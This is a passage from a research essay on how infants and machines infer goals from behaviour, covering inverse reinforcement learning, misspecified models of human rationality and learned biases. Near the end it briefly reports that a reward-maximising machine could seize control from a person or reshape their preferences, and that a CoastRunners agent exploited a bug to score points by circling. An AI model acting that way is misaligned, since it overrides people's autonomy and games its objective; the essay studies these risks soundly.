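In Xu and Cai's tests, more training on BabyView made V-JEPA's correct judgements about the impossible part of a scene more pronounced but improved its accuracy only modestly. The tests involved objects that vanish or change, so they do not measure whether the network predicts that a hand will pursue a toy.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes networks that learn words from SAYCam's video and speech. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, found that current methods for teaching networks language work poorly on infant video, because what people say often doesn't match what the camera shows. A parent might say "we'll see Grandma later" while the baby looks at a spoon. Networks learn much more easily from captioned pictures on the web.

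Even good results from such video might not carry over to other settings. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a network trained on SAYCam did very poorly on video from cameras worn by adults. SAYCam shows four homes from a baby's height, while the adult video comes from 923 people at 74 sites.

These failures don't show that babies need innate knowledge to understand agents. The 472 hours of video are about two months of one baby's experience, at eight waking hours a day. SAYCam begins when the children are about six months old, and most infants in looking-time studies already expect a hand to pursue the same toy by that age. The video also leaves out what the babies feel when they move, which Su and colleagues suggest may be important for learning physics. It could matter for learning about reaching too.

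### Scale or another route

One explanation for the progress of vision-language models is that they learn infants' expectations about agents when trained at a large enough scale. A model can predict pictures and text about people more easily if it represents what those people want, so a large enough model should learn to represent it. The rival explanation is that models get the right answers from other information, such as typical settings, familiar patterns of movement or descriptions of the experiments.

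The second explanation has good support for older models. They recognised intentions in rich scenes while failing at perspective-taking, and reversing a clip hardly changed some models' descriptions of it. Li and colleagues also made 45 pairs of questions in which a small change to the picture reversed the correct answer. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but poorly on the changed ones. Only some of the questions concern agents, though. One is about whether a bridge really narrows in the distance.

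The newer results fit the first explanation better. The four best models in Treger and Ullman's test treated animate and inanimate actors differently when the objects gave no clue to the answer. GPT-6 Astra almost always took the director's view into account. Neither result required engineers to build in the concept of an agent, which weakens the premise that machines don't readily acquire infants' assumptions from data alone. But newer models differ from older ones in their data and training methods as well as their size, so these results don't show that size made the difference.

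Treger and Ullman's case for built-in concepts now rests mainly on efficiency. They note that large models may learn from trillions of pieces of text and billions of captioned pictures. They suggest first training the visual part of a model on simple concepts such as animacy, which might reduce the data it needs. Their results with small networks make this worth trying, but a method that helps with 320 sequences of icons may add little to a model that has already learned to distinguish animate from inanimate things from other data.

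It is also possible that the best models succeed on Woodward-style videos because their training text describes Woodward's study. An experimenter could test this by adapting Woo and colleagues' design, in which a person keeps reaching to the same place whatever object is there. A model repeating Woodward's result would predict a reach for the old object, while one inferring the goal from behaviour would predict a reach to the old place.

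## When the expectation of efficient action misleads

A machine that has learned infants' expectations will still infer wrong goals from people who plan badly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes efficient action might infer that she wanted to lose sleep and be late. One who blames a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her paper so that she can write it again. In fact she underestimated the work, and an observer has to know how she plans, as well as what she wants, to reach that explanation.

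### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate what a person wants from how she acts on it. Her reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. Her planner, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns those values into behaviour. They prove that an observer who can assume any planner can fit any reward function to any behaviour, even when the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

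Suppose a woman walks to the same café every lunchtime. These explanations all predict exactly what she does:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To reach the café | She takes good routes to what she wants |
| To avoid the café | She always does the worst thing for what she wants |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | She takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment |
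| Nothing | She makes the same movements whatever she wants |

If β is −1 in the example of an agent taking two steps towards A, the agent favours the least efficient action and the inference reverses. The first step towards A lowers the probability that A is its goal from 0.5 to 0.119, and the second lowers it to 0.018. An observer who thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or −1 learns nothing about the goal from the steps, because an agent with a β of 1 that wants A and an agent with a β of −1 that wants B are equally likely to take them. An observer who is 95 per cent sure that β is 1 can never become more than 95 per cent sure that the goal is A, however many steps they see.

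If the agent stops at A, that is evidence against its being a perverse agent that wants B, because such an agent should keep walking away from B. But stopping at A fits a perverse agent that wants to avoid A, because reversing both the reward function and the planner always leaves behaviour unchanged.

When theories fit equally well, people often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can compute the woman's behaviour from any planner and reward function that fit it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the bottom two rows need little beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as possible. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such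 as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make the true explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. Even if they are wrong about that, simplicity doesn't distinguish the true explanation from its reverse.

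Observing the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem either, although it helps with other ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a proof that observing an agent in sufficiently varied environments can yield a reward function that works in new ones, even if the observer hasn't identified it completely. But inverse reinforcement learning starts by assuming how the agent chooses, which is the assumption in question here.

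### Whether infants' assumptions fill the gap

People often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that are "not learned from observations". Infants' expectations are good candidates for these assumptions. Expecting efficient action rules out the possibility that a woman always does the worst thing for getting what she wants. Expecting goals to be objects or places rules out the possibility that she wants only to make certain movements, and expecting actions to have goals rules out the possibility that she wants nothing.

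These expectations determine the sign of β, but they don't explain particular mistakes. After watching an agent waste effort, six-month-olds seemed to expect it to be efficient at a new barrier. That expectation is useful for prediction, but it would not help them work out that a student had misjudged how long a paper would take.

The argument doesn't show that the assumptions are innate. If babies come to understand reaching partly by reaching themselves, as Woodward and Sommerville propose, they have information that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. But babies would still have to assume that other people's minds work like their own, and they could not establish that by watching other people.

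### Which errors an observer can afford

An observer who gets the sign of β right can still be wrong about how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which wrong assumptions about how people choose still leave the inferred reward function usable. One standard is whether the inferred and true reward functions imply the same best behaviour, and the other is whether they rank all possible behaviour in the same order. The results assume unlimited data.

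| What the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β, if it is positive |
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |
| Any standard model, with the wrong discount rate or a wrong idea of what actions do | No guarantee | No guarantee |

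Using the wrong β matters little if it is positive, because β only multiplies the reward. If the observer's β is twice the true one, the inferred rewards will be half the true ones, but their order will be the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact. With limited data, however, a wrong β can make an observer too confident.

People also choose more carefully in some situations than in others, so one β may not describe them. If they still choose the best option most often in each situation, an observer can identify the best behaviour but may misjudge how much worse the alternatives are. When language models are trained on people's ratings, a rater may judge one answer carefully and fall for a trick in another, so *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the assumed rationality for each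 response. A systematic mistake can prevent the observer from identifying even the best behaviour. If a man who wants to stop smoking buys cigarettes on most days, his most common action is not the best one by his own standards.

The discount rate is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. An error in this rate can matter a lot. Suppose someone gets 990 points for entering a room, loses 10 for each step they stay, and loses 1,000 for leaving. At a rate of 0.99, entering and then leaving is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000, which is zero. Longer visits also add up to zero, so these points don't affect behaviour. At a rate of 0.98, the short visit is worth 10 points, which might outweigh everything else the person wants. With larger gains and losses, an even smaller error could do the same.

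Skalse and Abate (2024) measured such errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all behaviour the same way, and 1 means that they rank it in opposite ways. They proved that any error about the discount rate or about what actions do, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as very large.

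These are worst cases, and human preferences may rarely include huge rewards and penalties that cancel out. In an example from Skalse and Abate, the problem disappears because only one event has any value, so the discount rate doesn't affect which behaviour is best. An infant who assumes that a person wants one object makes a similar simplification. That assumption could protect an observer from this error if the person really does want only one thing.

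Tiny changes in behaviour can also produce large errors on this scale. If one person chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time and another 49.9 per cent, a Boltzmann observer will infer opposite preferences. But confusing the two might do little harm, because neither seems to care much which drink they get.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error about how someone behaves can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. However, their proof uses an imaginary person whose behaviour departs from the observer's model at exactly the actions that the observer recorded, which is unlikely in practice. Their main result is a limit on the average error:

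average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between real and assumed behaviour

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The result also requires, roughly, that if increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

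They tested the prediction on simulated people in three grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, then on data from ten real players. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the team made the assumed behaviour more like the players' real behaviour. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number.

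Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume the data identify a unique reward function, which they usually don't. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because a reward function and its exact opposite count as close if all their values are small. The two sets of results are compatible, though. A robot that has to work out which of ten objects someone wants might benefit steadily from a better model of people, while a system that tries to infer everything someone cares about has much less protection against errors in that model.

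*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method based on the wrong model of choice can still give a well-defined reward function that isn't the agent's own. We therefore can't tell from the output whether the model of choice was right.

### Learning how people make mistakes

A machine could try to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators overvalued the near future, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or too cautious about whether their moves would succeed. Half also had random noise in their choices.

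The team trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning, then worked backwards through it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The averages below come from their results for each demonstrator.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 87% | 47% |
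| Assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Use an exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

Learning worked about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and sometimes better, without the designer having to know which to choose. But it failed almost completely without an optimal planner to start from, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A machine can also become better at predicting people while getting worse at working out what they want. The failed version predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that inferred useful rewards.

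Shah and colleagues conclude that a neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best. But when the demonstrators were noisy, the neural planner trained using known rewards did better than the exact planner for five of the six.

The method used 8,000 demonstrations and assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every task, but a real person may estimate driving times well and writing times badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn directly which rewards go with which behaviour, without a separate model of planning. But any method that learns from known rewards needs someone to supply them, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers who study real people have to infer these rewards themselves.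 If they misunderstand the people's biases, the rewards they supply will contain the same mistakes as the machine's inferences.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that an observer can learn more from imperfect choices than from optimal ones if the observer understands the imperfections. Suppose one person values tea 1 unit more than coffee, and another values it 5 units more. If both always choose the better option, they always choose tea, and an observer can't tell whose preference is stronger. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the person with the weaker preference chooses tea 73 per cent of the time and the other 99 per cent of the time.

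Systematic mistakes can also help an observer infer what someone wants. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who had one of four possible reward functions, some of which valued speed more than others. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged between two other cars whatever their preference, so the observer learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, they tried to overtake by going off the road, but only if they cared enough about speed. The observer then learned roughly as much as it would from narrowing the four possibilities to two.

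The observer gets this benefit only by modelling the mistakes correctly. Treating a systematically biased person as noisy often gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original probabilities. For example, a shortsighted agent may go to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noise will infer that the larger reward is hardly better. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias gave better results than assuming noise, even if the observer misjudged how strong the bias was.

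This supports having programs assume that agents plan only part of the way. But such a program still has to determine whether someone who takes the nearer reward is shortsighted or likes it better. Watching the person choose when both rewards are close would help distinguish the two. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies a related method to what people pay attention to.

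People's mistakes also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. An observer who treats the early choices as settled preferences will recommend the wrong films.

They prove results for two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner eventually does almost as well, on average, as if they had chosen the best option every time. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming that the learner's last choice was the best one, but no method is guaranteed to recover how strong the learner's preferences are. A Boltzmann learner still sometimes chooses worse options after learning how good each one is. If the observer knows β, they can work out how much better one option is than another from how often the learner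 chooses each. Someone who ends up watching nothing but thrillers therefore reveals less about how strongly they prefer them than someone who sometimes watches a comedy.

### Detours that reveal something hidden

Sometimes an action looks inefficient only because the observer is wrong about the options. Suppose a man who loves spicy food orders a medium curry because the kitchen can make only mild or medium. An observer who thinks he could have had medium, hot or very hot will infer that he dislikes spice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, such errors can lead a robot to infer the opposite of what a person wants.

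The same assumption of efficiency can lead the observer to the missing fact, as it seemed to when 12-month-olds inferred an obstacle they couldn't see. Suppose a courier makes a wide detour across a car park that looks empty. An observer might compare three explanations:

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of this detour if it is true | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
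| Something blocks the direct path | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| She has an errand along the way | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| She is walking carelessly | 80% | 1% | 6% |

Carelessness is the most likely explanation beforehand, but it rarely produces this particular detour. If the observer doesn't consider a hidden obstacle, the probability of an errand rises to 79 per cent, and the observer may invent a reason for her to visit that part of the car park. Watching other people would help, because several strangers who make the same detour probably share an obstacle rather than an errand.

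An observer may also not know how an action achieves its goal. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, uses the example of someone posting a letter. To a person who has never heard of a postal service, putting paper into a metal box and walking away makes no sense as a way to send a message. Inferring that the sender has a strange belief about the box wouldn't help. Uchiyama proposes that this failure to find a goal can be a cue that the environment works in a way the observer doesn't know about.

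He calls the ability to make this inference "theory of environment". An observer with this ability imagines mechanisms that would make the action useful, then tests them. For example, they might put a letter in the box and see whether a friend receives it. This differs from imitation, in which the observer treats the movement itself as the goal and copies it.

A machine could do something similar by reserving some probability for a mechanism missing from its model. Suppose it gives this possibility 1 per cent. Suppose also that it gives posting a letter a probability of 5 per cent if such a mechanism exists, but only 0.1 per cent under the goals in its model. After observing one person post a letter, the machine should raise the probability of an unknown mechanism to 34 per cent. After observing a second person do it, the machine should raise it to 96 per cent.

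Uchiyama presents no experiments, so we don't yet know whether people make this inference in the way he describes. Assuming an unknown mechanism can also mislead, because it can explain any action. Thousands of people touch wood for luck, for example, though it has no effect. Testing can show whether an action works, as using a postbox does, or is only a superstition, but a robot should be careful about testing an unfamiliar lever in a factory.

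### Groups, bodies and habits

The infant experiments mostly involve one agent pursuing one simple goal. Infants also expected a pair of agents to keep their total effort low, so the assumption of efficiency can extend to a team with a shared goal. The assumption works less well when members of a group want different things.

Suppose three friends vote on dinner. One ranks pizza first, then curry, then sushi; another ranks curry first, then sushi, then pizza; and the third ranks sushi first, then pizza, then curry. If they vote on two options at a time, the group will choose pizza over curry, curry over sushi, and sushi over pizza, each by two votes to one. An observer who treats the group as one agent with a stable ranking must treat at least one of these choices as a mistake, even though nobody made a mistake. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward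 to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Movements that are easy for one person can be hard for another. If a wheelchair user takes a 60-metre ramp instead of ten steps, an observer who judges effort by what an average walker finds hard may infer that she wanted something on the ramp. Infants' expectations may not be much help here, since babies have accepted arm movements that no real arm could make, as long as the path was efficient. A machine could learn how much effort different movements take for each person. If someone uses ramps wherever she is going, she probably finds steps hard, while a detour on the way to only one destination is more likely to reflect a goal.

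Habits are harder to interpret. Someone who checks a locked door five times may want to be sure it is locked, or may wish they could stop checking. The movements could be identical, so it would be better to ask the person.

Deciding that someone is irrational can also be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine trying to maximise an imperfectly rational person's reward could do better by taking control away from the person. It might also change what the person wants to something easier to satisfy. They compare this to a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then takes their purchases as evidence that they really like the products.

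### AI agents

Effort may be a poor guide to what a software agent wants. A person who tries 1,000 passwords by hand probably wants very much to get into the account. A program can try 1,000 in a moment with almost no effort, so the number of attempts is weak evidence of how much it values success. The goal may also belong to the person who instructed the program, just as a remote-controlled car's goal belongs to the person steering it.

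Assumptions about what people usually want can mislead too. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It didn't finish the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. An observer who expects boats to race would think it was very bad at racing. Assuming efficiency leads to a better answer here, since the agent was good at getting points.

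Shah and colleagues' method needs tasks with known rewards, which designers often have because they know the reward they used to train an agent. But the agent may learn something that only coincided with the reward during training, just as the video transformer learned when keys disappear but not why. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concerns the wider problem of how far we can predict an agent from its behaviour alone.

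With software, an observer may also be able to examine its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She would make the same call whether she wanted to win his money and thought her cards would beat his, or wanted to flatter him by losing and took his confidence as a sign that he had the better hand.

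If Alice were a program, an observer could tell the two apart by reading its code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the observer would need to know what the program's variables stand for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might hold the chance of losing, which would reverse the inferred goal again.
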